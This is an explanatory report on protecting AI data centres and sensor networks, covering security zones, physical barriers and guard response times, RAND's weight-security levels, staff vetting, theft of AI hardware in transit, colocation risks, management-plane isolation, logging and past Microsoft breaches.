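# Security and Responsibility in AI Data Centres and Sensor Networks

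## What needs protecting, and from whom?

An AI data centre is a facility where companies train artificial-intelligence (AI) models or run them for users. A sensor network is a set of devices that measure something in the physical world, together with the links that carry their readings to the people or software that use them. Many AI systems do their computing in data centres and get some of their data from sensor networks. Securing either one takes physical barriers, careful software and well-designed chips. It also takes agreements between firms, because one firm often owns the building and another the computers, and a third may own the model.

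### From the fence to the chip

Older data centres typically filled one city building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, according to *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026). The largest AI sites have millions of square feet of floor space across hundreds or even thousands of acres, and need hundreds of megawatts of power, sometimes a gigawatt. Substations and cooling equipment are inside the same fence as the buildings. Few people work there once construction ends. Goldman and Rapp cite a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs, including security staff, for a typical data centre.

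Each building has halls containing rows of racks, metal cabinets about the size of a closet that each hold a stack of servers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amy Harder, an Axios journalist who toured a test hall in Ashburn, Virginia, noticed the roar of fans first and saw the cooling pipes through a glass floor. Each server is a complete computer, but in an AI site most of the arithmetic happens on its accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that specialise in the calculations AI needs. Microsoft fits up to 72 GPUs into one rack at its Fairwater sites, and the rack draws 140 kilowatts, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*. Goldman and Rapp give a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, so the accelerators in a full rack would cost very roughly $1.8 million to $2.9 million.

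Smaller computers control this machinery. A server's motherboard has a baseboard management controller (BMC), which can restart or reconfigure the server even when its operating system is off. The BMC, the accelerators and many other parts run firmware, which is software stored in the device itself that remains when the operating system is reinstalled. The building's power, cooling and doors have their own control systems, which engineers call operational technology (OT).

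### Four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides a site's computers by function rather than by walls and racks. This draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered SP 800-239, adapts a four-zone plan that NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers.

A user's question to a chatbot passes through most of the zones in the plan. It first enters the access zone, which checks the user's identity. An AI gateway there sends the question to a suitable server and often logs the question and the answer. The access zone also contains data transfer nodes, machines that move large datasets in and out of the site. The server is in the computing zone, which contains the accelerators and the fast networks that connect them. Training also happens there. If the answer depends on a company document, the model may fetch it from the data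 storage zone, whose disks and file systems hold raw training data, processed data and saved models.

Administrators work from the management zone. Its software configures servers, schedules jobs and tracks user permissions, and its monitoring tools serve the security team. A separate network connects this zone to the BMCs. That network and the BMCs make up the management plane, and an intruder who reaches it could alter servers below the operating system.

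Guo and Tomlinson's plan covers only computers. They leave the perimeter, building, operational technology, supply chain and staff to other work, and they write that established standards for AI data centre security do not yet exist.

### What is worth stealing, altering or stopping

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the asset that has received the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them for two reasons. First, the weights are the product of everything spent on data, computing and research (RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra). A thief who has them needs only the model's general design and enough computing to run it. Second, weights are easier to defend than ideas, since few jobs require reading the whole file.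 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, secrecy no longer matters for that model, though users still need to know that nobody has altered the copy they run.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model's state that engineers save during training so they can restart after a failure, deserve similar care. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to get around an otherwise good defence.

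Training data is expensive to collect, and someone who can change it can change the model. Users' data includes their questions, the documents they upload and sometimes medical or financial records that privacy law covers. The hardware is valuable both for use and for resale. Continuous service also needs protecting, because customers build products on it and a long training run loses money whenever it stops. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds the research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such know-how is harder to contain than a file of weights, since an employee can give it away in a conversation.

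Security engineers describe what can go wrong with three terms:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. A thief who copies the weights breaches it, and the developer, whose own copy is still in place, may notice nothing.
- Integrity means that data and machines stay as their owners intend. An attacker who slips false examples into the training data breaches it.
- Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker who shuts down the cooling breaches it.

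Integrity and availability can also fail without an attacker. Some defective chips pass their factory tests and later return wrong results without warning. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the largest sites, and that a single failed server can halt a training run that lasts weeks.

### How an AI site differs from an ordinary data centre

Ordinary data centres also hold valuable data and expensive machines, but an AI site concentrates more value in one place. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, models the annual cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, most of it exposed to anything that happens at that location. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Much of what is produced by spending on these sites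 can be stored in one set of files.

Densely packed accelerators make racks so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors used in cloud-era halls. They also produce so much heat that the computers depend closely on the cooling plant. Customers may also share accelerators, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not clear a chip's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

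Network traffic inside the site is heavy because training splits one calculation across thousands of chips. Each chip computes its share, then all of them exchange corrections to the weights before the next step can begin. Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys to keep the cables short, since delay on any of them slows the cluster, and every GPU there connects to every other, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Networks this fast are difficult to monitor for intruders.

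*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the size of frontier weights as a help to defenders, because nobody can memorise terabytes and moving them covertly is difficult. Guo and Tomlinson stress how quickly an insider could take data out. The two views are compatible, because a file that moves between racks in moments may take far longer to leave the site if the site's outside connection is slow. Some high-security sites can also limit the transfer rate at their gateways.

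The last difference is the small number of suppliers. Demand for AI hardware has produced a supply chain that Guo and Tomlinson call concentrated and poorly secured, and IAPS adds that AI data centres depend on some components from China. Some new AI sites accept processors with weaker isolation because GPUs are scarce, according to an analysis by the firm Lava Labs reported in SecurityWeek.

### Where sensor networks come in

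Sensor networks can include cameras, microphones, radar units, thermometers and heart monitors. A water company, for example, might fit vibration sensors to its pumps. Each sensor sends its readings by radio to a gateway, a small computer nearby that collects them and forwards them over the internet or a private line. At the data centre, a data transfer node receives the readings and storage systems keep them. A model in the computing zone is then trained on them, or checks them for the pattern of a failing bearing. Some companies instead run the model close to the sensors, on low-power accelerators, and send on only its results.

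Confidentiality, integrity and availability apply to sensor networks as well. A stranger who watches a hospital's camera feed breaches confidentiality, and one who warms a thermometer by hand breaches integrity without touching a computer. Availability matters most to models that train or act on data as it arrives. Guo and Tomlinson describe attacks that stop such data from reaching the training process in time. Many sensors, unlike servers, stand in streets, fields and factories where passers-by can reach them.

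Data centres contain sensor networks of their own. BMCs report temperature, power draw and fan speed, and the building's OT uses similar readings to control cooling.

### The attackers, and five levels of protection

Ordinary thieves want equipment they can resell. Criminal groups may steal data, or lock a company out of its own systems until it pays. Insiders are employees or contractors who abuse access they already have, or who expose something by mistake. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Rival firms want models and designs, and may recruit an insider to get them. States can do all of this with more people and more patience. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have entered critical US networks and stayed undetected for months or years. States can also use force, as in the drone strikes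 on data centres in 2026.

RAND turned this range into a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full, with the people, time and money that an attacker might use in one operation.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Upper range of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
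| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
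| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

RAND claims less for its higher security levels. It says an SL1 system can "likely" thwart its attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations at that level. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

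RAND also built the scale around a single harm, the theft of model weights. A site could meet SL4 and still be shut down by an attack on its power supply. The scale also does not account for burglars who only want to resell the GPUs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who are drafting a standard for SL5, widen the aim to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all a developer's critical assets.

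There is little public evidence of which security levels companies have reached. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but said that no public source states this. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology would now allow an SL5 site that only runs trained models, provided its users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Training is harder to isolate, and the task force behind the draft SL5 standard is working towards 2028 or 2029.

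### Who is involved

An AI developer, a company that trains models, might need several thousand accelerators for a year but own none. It could rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing on servers it controls. The cloud provider may own the servers but lease the hall that houses them from a site operator, which manages the power, cooling and guards. Leasing space for one's own servers in a shared building is called colocation.

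The cloud provider is a tenant in the site operator's building, and the developer is a tenant on the cloud provider's servers. Vendors make and maintain the hardware and software everyone else uses, from accelerators and firmware to cooling pumps and cameras. Regulators set and enforce legal duties, and one site may answer to several regulators.

Each party controls only part of what protects the model. The site operator's guards control who reaches the racks, but they have no passwords for the servers. The cloud provider's administrators control the management plane and may be able to read what a customer is running unless the hardware prevents it. The developer controls its own software and who may use the weights, but it cannot see who enters the data hall. Each party therefore has to trust the others. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in which users want to keep their data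 private, model owners want to keep their weights safe, and operators need protection from harmful code that tenants might bring in.

Some developers avoid part of this by training models in their own data centres. Such a company operates the site itself and does not rely on a landlord or cloud provider, though it will usually still depend on vendors for its equipment.

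## How is entry to the building and the racks controlled?

A site operator surrounds its computers with a series of barriers and lets fewer people through each successive one. A delivery driver has to pass the gate, and a plumber may need to reach the cooling plant, but neither needs to open a rack. Layouts vary, and smaller sites merge some of the steps below.

### From the fence to the rack

Suppose a server manufacturer sends an engineer to replace a failed accelerator. The engineer first comes to the fence, where nobody checks identities. The fence keeps out casual trespassers and slows others, while cameras and vibration sensors record anyone who climbs or cuts it. Substations and cooling equipment often stand in the open behind the fence, so an attacker with a rifle or a drone can damage them without crossing it.

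At the gate, a guard checks the engineer's identity document against a list of visitors whom employees have approved in advance, and records the time and the vehicle's number plate. The guard may also search the vehicle, but cannot tell whether someone has altered the parts inside a sealed server.

In the lobby, a receptionist checks the document again, records which employee is responsible for the visit and hands over a temporary badge. The badge opens a few doors and expires that evening. An employee then comes to escort the engineer. The badge is a weak point because the engineer could lend or copy it. Some intruders also get past reception by posing as a colleague who has forgotten a pass.

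The next step is an access vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. A reader checks the badge and a fingerprint or iris, and sensors check that only one person is inside. This prevents tailgating, in which someone follows an authorised person in. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a second check on entry to critical areas because it makes a cloned badge less useful. The system logs each entry and each refusal. But fire codes generally require that people can get out in an emergency, so an intruder may set off the fire alarm to release the doors. Racks cannot fit through a vestibule built for one person, so heavy equipment comes in through the loading dock, which needs its own guards and records.

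The vestibule leads to the data hall, which has another reader on its door and cameras covering the aisles. In a shared building, anyone visiting one tenant's racks can often walk past everyone else's. Many tenants therefore put their racks in a cage, a steel mesh enclosure with its own lock, entry log and list of permitted people. Mesh lets cooling air through, but it also lets a passer-by look in, take photographs or leave a small radio receiver nearby. If the mesh stops short of the ceiling, an intruder can climb over it.

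The rack door is the last barrier. An electronic lock logs who opened it and when, while an ordinary key leaves no record. Once the door is open, the engineer can reach drives, cables and ports, and could pull out a disk or plug in a device within seconds. The only safeguards left are the escort and the camera, and a security guard acting as escort may not know what a proper repair looks like. Careful operators tie each visit to a work order that names the machine and the part, and check afterwards that nothing else has changed.

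Most of these checks depend on computers. Badge readers, door controllers and cameras share a network, and someone who breaks into it might unlock doors or erase the record of an entry. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* lists access control among the building systems an attacker could compromise. Anthony Ferrante of FTI Consulting, a former White House cyber official, told the outlet that people overlook such systems.

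### How long the barriers must hold

An intruder with enough time and the right tools can get through any of these barriers. The barriers are meant to delay the intruder until guards arrive, which works only if the delay remaining after the first alarm is longer than the guards' response time. Delay before the alarm does not help, because no guards are on the way yet.

A hypothetical site has three barriers that would delay an intruder for 30, 90 and 240 seconds, and guards who need 300 seconds to arrive. Each barrier has a sensor that raises the alarm as soon as someone starts work on it.

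| Barrier where the first alarm sounds | Delay remaining | Result against a 300-second response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 + 90 + 240 = 360 seconds | Guards arrive 60 seconds early |
| Second | 90 + 240 = 330 seconds | Guards arrive 30 seconds early |
| Third | 240 seconds | Guards arrive 60 seconds late |

These margins are small. If the sensor on the second barrier reacts only when the door gives way, 90 seconds have already passed and the guards arrive too late. The response time also has to include the minute or so someone needs to check a camera and decide that the alarm is real. If that takes 45 seconds, the total response time is 345 seconds, and only an alarm at the first barrier is early enough.

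It also matters which barrier an operator strengthens. Another 90 seconds of delay at the innermost barrier would be enough in all three cases, but at the fence it would not help if the alarm first sounds at the second or third barrier. A cheap sensor on the fence may therefore be worth more than a thicker fence, if it does not produce so many false alarms that guards begin to respond slowly.

How long guards have to respond also depends on the intruder's purpose. A saboteur only has to reach the rack, but a thief also has to get the equipment out. This gives the guards more time, especially when the target is a full rack on a concrete slab rather than a drive that fits in a pocket. An intruder who enters as an employee or contractor may not trigger any alarm.

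### Ordinary protection and the SL5 draft

RAND's baseline describes what a well-run ordinary site would do. Badges, biometric readers, guards and surveillance control who enters, and the operator keeps camera footage and entry logs for 90 days. RAND lists much the same physical measures for places that hold model weights, where only authorised people may enter and the site uses badges, guards and surveillance.

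Each of these controls is described in a single line, with no figure for how long a wall should hold or how quickly guards should arrive, so a site could have all of them and still fail the timing test. The baseline also requires footage to be kept for only 90 days. If someone plants a device in a server and the developer finds it six months later, the footage of the visit will be gone unless the operator kept it longer than required.

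The baseline also covers retired hardware. RAND recommends storing it securely, recording everyone who handles it, and destroying it so that nobody can recover data or weights. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but solid-state drives keep theirs for years. If the operator has encrypted a drive from the start, erasing the key makes the data unreadable, and shredding the drive afterwards guards against a mistake in that process. Accelerators have a high resale value, which gives owners a reason to destroy the drives and sell the rest. Owners who do this need a custody record showing that every drive was removed before the sale.

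Thiergart and colleagues, in their preliminary draft for SL5, start from a much stricter model, borrowed from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for building rooms in which intelligence staff handle secret material. Every system with network access to the protected models would have to be inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous enclosure, with sound insulation against eavesdroppers and protection wherever a pipe or duct passes through. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be shielded and must not open. Every entrance has a vestibule, and motion sensors cover the space inside.

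The draft also covers leaks that don't require entry. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and causes small changes in the power supply, which a skilled listener can sometimes use to work out what a machine is processing. Governments call the countermeasures TEMPEST. In a Red Zone, they include metal shielding around the space, separately conditioned power and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Cables carrying traffic from those systems out of the zone must run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted.

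These measures make sense against a state with patience and specialised equipment. A burglar who wants GPUs has no use for radio leakage, so an operator worried only about burglary would benefit more from guards who respond faster. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much of ICD 705 should apply, because that depends on whether a developer fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the loss of research ideas.

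Unlike the baseline, ICD 705 sets response times. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes (the 300 seconds in the example above) where secret material is lying in the open, and within 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved containers before leaving. With a 15-minute response, the example's 360 seconds of barriers would fall 9 minutes short, and the locked container would have to delay an intruder for that long. Staff can't lock a running server in a safe at night, so the 5-minute limit seems to suit an AI site better.

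In the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, approves the finished facility. The approver may therefore work for the company that paid for it.

### Who may be trusted inside

The SL5 draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels by how close they come to the models and critical systems. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including staff one level down and vendor engineers, needs a continuous escort from the highest level, and everything they do must be logged.

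Under the two-person rule, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, or at least an inattentive colleague. The rule is also expensive. On a plain reading, one visiting repair engineer takes up the time of two of the most thoroughly vetted people on the site. Hardware fails so often that a large site would need many such people on every shift, and each one is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

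Vetting under the draft begins with a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The top two levels add interviews with the candidate and with people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff from the third level up must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level adds notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. The company also monitors staff between screenings, more closely at the higher levels.

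A private company cannot vet applicants as thoroughly as a government can. Government investigators can compare an applicant's answers with intelligence and police files that are closed to employers. In the United States, an employer that buys a background report must first get the applicant's written permission, and must share the report with the applicant before rejecting them because of it. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. It also limits when employers can reject people for their national origin or citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Some states and cities limit questions about criminal records. European data protection law allows private firms to handle such records only where specific legislation permits it. A company with sites in several countries may have to run a different check in each.

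Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, access to government information or new legislation before their screening could match the threat, and they list this as an open question. NIST's guidance, which the draft reprints, points to compelling evidence that conflict with colleagues or lasting resentment precedes some insider crimes, but warns that monitoring personnel records for these signs raises serious privacy concerns. The draft therefore relies on escorts and paired staff to make up for what vetting misses.

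### Where the thefts happen

Thieves have stolen more than $100 million of AI equipment since June 2026, according to the most widely repeated estimate. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* both take the figure from an NBC News report, which attributed it to technology industry leaders and investigators. It is therefore a single estimate, not a tally of police records.

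The estimate is still plausible. NBC identified about two dozen thefts across the United States since 2025. Wilkins reports that $13 million of equipment was stolen from a trailer bound for a data centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, and that a $10 million server rack disappeared on its way to Texas. Tom's Hardware reports a $38 million loss in Reno, Nevada, in 2026. A few thefts of that size would make up most of the total.

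Broader figures support this. CargoNet, a business of the data company Verisk, collects cargo theft reports from the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) covers all kinds of goods, from copper to seafood, and puts losses for the quarter at $304.6 million, up from $135.7 million a year earlier. The number of incidents fell by 26 percent over the same period, to 677, so a small number of very large thefts caused the increase. Verisk counted only 547 incidents in the third quarter.

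Overhaul, which sells supply-chain security and so profits when shippers worry about theft, has separately counted more than $150 million in AI equipment losses since it began tracking them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). Its total probably includes some of the cases behind NBC's estimate, so the two figures should not be added together.

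The $100 million figure covers equipment in transit, and none of the thefts described in these reports was a break-in at a working data centre. The closest case was in December 2024, when thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse a day before they were due to go to a server maker.

Many of the thieves use deception. They break into a trucking company's email, find a valuable shipment and change the delivery details, or send a driver who poses as the real carrier. Verisk notes that computing equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary freight with ordinary security. In *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026), David Warrick of Overhaul says that crime rings have recruited some drivers and warehouse operators.

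Reports of violence are harder to confirm. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes two cases in California in which a car hit the vehicle escorting a truck and the truck then disappeared. Both accounts come from Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant. Wired, which first published them, could not verify them independently. An Overhaul executive said police sources had told him about one of the crashes. Pachuca and two others in the industry suspect the truck drivers were involved.

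So the barriers at the site would not have prevented these losses. A load that would sit behind a guarded gate, a vestibule and a locked cage at the site may have only a driver and a padlock to protect it the day before. The remedies for theft in transit are confirming each pickup by telephone on a known number, vetting drivers, hiding what a load contains, and using trackers that thieves cannot easily jam or remove. The timing rule also applies in transit, and a truck on an empty highway may be far from any guard.

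Thefts from trucks do not show that data centres are secure. Thieves who want hardware to resell go where it is easiest to take, which is little evidence of whether a spy could get into a hall. The owner will notice a missing truck by the next morning but may never discover a copied drive or a planted device. New servers on a truck normally hold no model weights, so the owner loses money and time but no model. If police recover the equipment, the owner has to consider whether someone has tampered with it.

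### Neighbours in the same building

In colocation data centres, where several companies rent space in the same building, some of the people who can reach a rack are tenants renting the one next to it. Shah and Feldman (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that American and Chinese companies increasingly lease space in the same buildings, particularly in Southeast Asia, where both compete for scarce capacity. They write that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres and roughly a fifth of its computing capacity. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department.

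They argue that a hostile tenant does not need to break in. A Chinese company, bound by Chinese intelligence laws, could lease a rack inches from one on which an American developer trains its models, and landlords rarely tell tenants who else is on the floor. Workers, many of them local contractors on short jobs, swap servers constantly. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or replace a part with an altered one.

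A neighbour passes the fence, lobby and vestibule legitimately, without setting off an alarm. In the earlier delay calculation, that leaves only the 240-second barrier, while the guards need 300 seconds to respond. The cage and the rack lock then have to provide the delay that the operator meant to spread over the whole site.

Shah and Feldman cite no case in which one tenant tampered with another's machines. This offers little reassurance, since a careful spy would leave little trace and a victim would have reasons to keep quiet. But they only assert that a tenant could "easily" get around cameras and keycard doors, and how true that is depends on the building. It is believable in an open hall where one key fits many racks, but much less so where a developer has a closed cage, its own cameras and its own staff to watch every repair.

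A developer can also lease a whole hall or building, or require the landlord to name the other tenants. Shah and Feldman want US regulators to set minimum standards for access, staff screening and incoming hardware at sites with sensitive AI projects. But most of the new construction is abroad, where those regulators have no jurisdiction and a developer gets only the protections it can negotiate.

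## How are the servers, networks and model files guarded?

Someone who cannot get near a rack may still reach its servers over a network, even from another country. To guard against this, operators restrict what each person and program may do on the servers and record what they do.

### One request to copy a checkpoint

Suppose an administrator wants to copy a 2-terabyte checkpoint from the main storage system to a few servers elsewhere on the site, where engineers will test it. The checkpoint comes from late in training, when checkpoints are most valuable to a thief. Practice varies, but a careful company would handle the request roughly as follows.

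The administrator first proves who they are. A password is not enough, because people reuse passwords and sometimes type them into fake login pages. The site therefore uses multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof, typically a small hardware key that works only with the genuine page. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) requires this for entry to a supercomputer and again whenever someone switches to another account inside. The draft adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue to scientific supercomputers, whose layout AI sites largely share. The final version was published in 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

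The administrator then connects to a bastion host, a hardened server that is the only approved way into the management zone. The draft overlay keeps this route separate from the ones ordinary users take, for example by giving it its own network. Someone with a stolen user password therefore cannot reach the login page for the administrators' tools.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its holder's job requires, so logging in does not by itself give the administrator access to the file. Guo and colleagues apply this principle zone by zone, and permission in one zone does not automatically carry over to the next. Users may log in to the access zone and to the computing servers that the scheduling software has assigned to their job. They can read and write their own files through the storage software, but only administrators may log in to the storage servers.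 Administrators with full control of the system also keep a separate, ordinary account for everyday work, which limits the damage if they run something harmful by mistake.

In this example, the administrator can repair the storage system but does not have permanent permission to read checkpoints. The administrator therefore has to specify the file, the destination and the reason in each request, and any permission expires after two hours.

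The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the most capable models and on the encryption keys that protect them. At least one of the two must come from the highest sensitivity level. The draft calls for technical enforcement, for instance by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. This is stronger than an "approve" button, because an intruder who takes over the approval software still lacks half the key. The NIST text that the draft reprints suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation does not prevent boredom, though, and an approver who sees forty requests a day may approve them all without reading them.

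Finally, the storage server checks the permission again, confirms that the receiving machine is the one named in the request, and sends the file in encrypted form. The system logs each step. Someone has to delete the copy after the tests, and this step is easy to forget. Until the copy is deleted, the test servers need the same protection as the main storage. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US policy research group, therefore recommends treating every place that stores checkpoints as a high-privilege system.

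### Zero trust and its limits

Older company networks check users at the edge and rarely check them again, so an intruder who gets past the edge, or an employee already inside, can move from machine to machine. Under zero trust, each request must carry proof of who or what is making it. The system checks that proof and the requester's permissions every time, whether the request comes from inside or outside the network. Software also needs its own identity and permissions. This includes AI agents that act without a person at the keyboard, which Guo and Tomlinson count among a site's insiders.

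Zero trust confines an intruder to what the captured machine or account could already reach. This is useful because most machines and accounts don't need access to the weights. But a server that runs a model normally holds the weights in memory in readable form (encrypting data during processing is meant to change this), so an attacker who controls that server can read them without requesting access. Guo and Tomlinson's claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component is therefore too strong.

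Repeat logins fit badly with long training runs. Thousands of servers exchange data for weeks, and if one pauses for a login, the others must wait. Guo and colleagues therefore allow connections between servers without a second factor once a user is inside, as long as the user's identity stays the same. They note that supercomputer sites often never require users to log in again. Their design still requires administrators in the management and storage zones to do so at normal intervals. This seems a sensible compromise, but an intruder who hijacks a session in the computing zone may be able to keep it for as long as the job runs.

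### Why the management plane matters most

In a data centre with thousands of servers, administrators use each server's baseboard management controller (BMC) to deal with a freeze without walking to the rack. Through the BMC they can turn the server off and on, change its startup settings, choose what software it starts from and install new firmware.

An intruder with the same access can do all of this. For example, they could restart a server from their own disk image and read any storage that the owner had not encrypted. Security software installed on the server would not help, because it would not be running. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in BMCs, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote control, and ways to cross from the BMC into the server.

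FAI warns that a compromise here can cascade across a cluster. This can happen because administrators run thousands of nearly identical machines with a few shared tools. If the BMCs share a password, anyone who steals it can get into all of them. If they take their firmware from one update server, whoever controls that server may be able to change every machine at once. Control of the software that schedules jobs and configures servers gives an intruder similar reach. By contrast, an intruder who breaks into one user's job gets only that user's data.

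Isolating the management plane makes it harder to attack. FAI recommends putting it in "Tier 0", the category for systems that would expose everything that depends on them if compromised. In practice, the BMCs sit on their own network, which cannot be reached from the internet or from users' jobs, and administrators enter only through the bastion host. Each BMC has its own password and can communicate with the management servers but not with other BMCs, so an attacker who breaks into one cannot use it to reach the next. An operator can also divide the network into sections of a few racks each and require two people to approve any firmware update that crosses sections.

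Isolating the management network leaves gaps. A server has an internal connection to its own baseboard management controller (BMC), so a customer who rents the whole machine may be able to attack the BMC without going through the isolated network. Isolation also doesn't protect against a dishonest administrator. A developer that rents its servers has to rely on the cloud provider for all of these protections.

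### Logs and alarms

A site can log every login, refusal, permission change, restart, firmware update and read of a sensitive file. It cannot keep everything in detail, because a job running on 10,000 servers may produce 10,000 records of the same event. Guo and colleagues warn that a logging system that overflows can cause failures elsewhere, particularly on servers without disks, which have nowhere else to put their records. They recommend storing logs centrally. Keeping the central store on a separate system also makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence.

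The draft overlay calls for the most detailed logs in the management zone, followed by the access zone, and the least detailed in the storage and computing zones. This makes sense for a supercomputer, where an attacker can do the most damage through the administrators' tools. But an AI site keeps its model weights in the storage and computing zones. Detailed logs of access to the checkpoint files alone would fix much of this problem, and they would add few records because few people and programs should ever open those files.

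Software looks for intruders in these records by learning what is normal and flagging departures from it. Guo and Tomlinson suggest monitoring how tenants use the system, who reads which data and models, and which programs communicate with each other. Suppose the administrator in the example usually copies one checkpoint a week during working hours. Six copies at three in the morning to a server that has never received one would be unusual enough to justify a phone call.

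Most unusual events are innocent. If a site records a million file reads a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 1,000 false alarms daily. They can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but then a patient intruder who stays close to normal behaviour will go undetected. An insider whose job is to copy checkpoints may not look unusual.

A firewall at the edge of a site can inspect each piece of incoming or outgoing traffic and block any that breaks its rules. This works because the traffic passes through a few known points at manageable speeds. FAI finds that the networks connecting accelerators have no such inspection points. They carry far more traffic, and checking it would slow training. Much of the data also moves directly from one machine's memory to another's, bypassing the operating system, where security software would normally examine it. Even if the data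 were inspected, stolen weights would be hard to tell apart from a legitimate correction to the weights, because both are long lists of numbers.

To avoid delaying traffic in and out of a system, Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy and letting the original through. The operator then finds out about a theft but does not stop it. Inside the cluster, even a copy may be too large to examine, so the practical substitute is to record which machines exchanged data and how much.

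The sources also disagree about encrypting this internal traffic. Guo and colleagues say it may not be practical yet and accept private networks with no outside route instead. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators that handle the most sensitive models to encrypt everything they send each other, which would take hardware that vendors may need years to develop. The two documents address different attackers.

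After an alarm, someone has to decide whether to stop the cluster and investigate, and FAI points out that lost computing time complicates this decision. Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt site is $8.5 billion a year, so each idle day costs about $23 million. A company therefore has a strong incentive to wait for better evidence before stopping the cluster.

### Which controls have failed

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had entered its corporate systems by trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked. The account belonged to an old test system and had no multi-factor authentication. The group used it to reach an old test application that had far more privileges than it needed, then read the email of senior executives and security staff. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped the attack at the start, and least privilege would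 have kept it inside the test system.

A breach at Microsoft earlier in 2023 was more troubling because the identity checks accepted the intruders. A Chinese group obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. The group then read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft should have retired the key years before, and a flaw in its software let a key meant for consumer accounts give access to business accounts. Zero trust would not have helped much, since it depends on the keys that sign proofs of identity. Logging did help, as State Department staff noticed the intrusion in detailed records that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive subscriptions.

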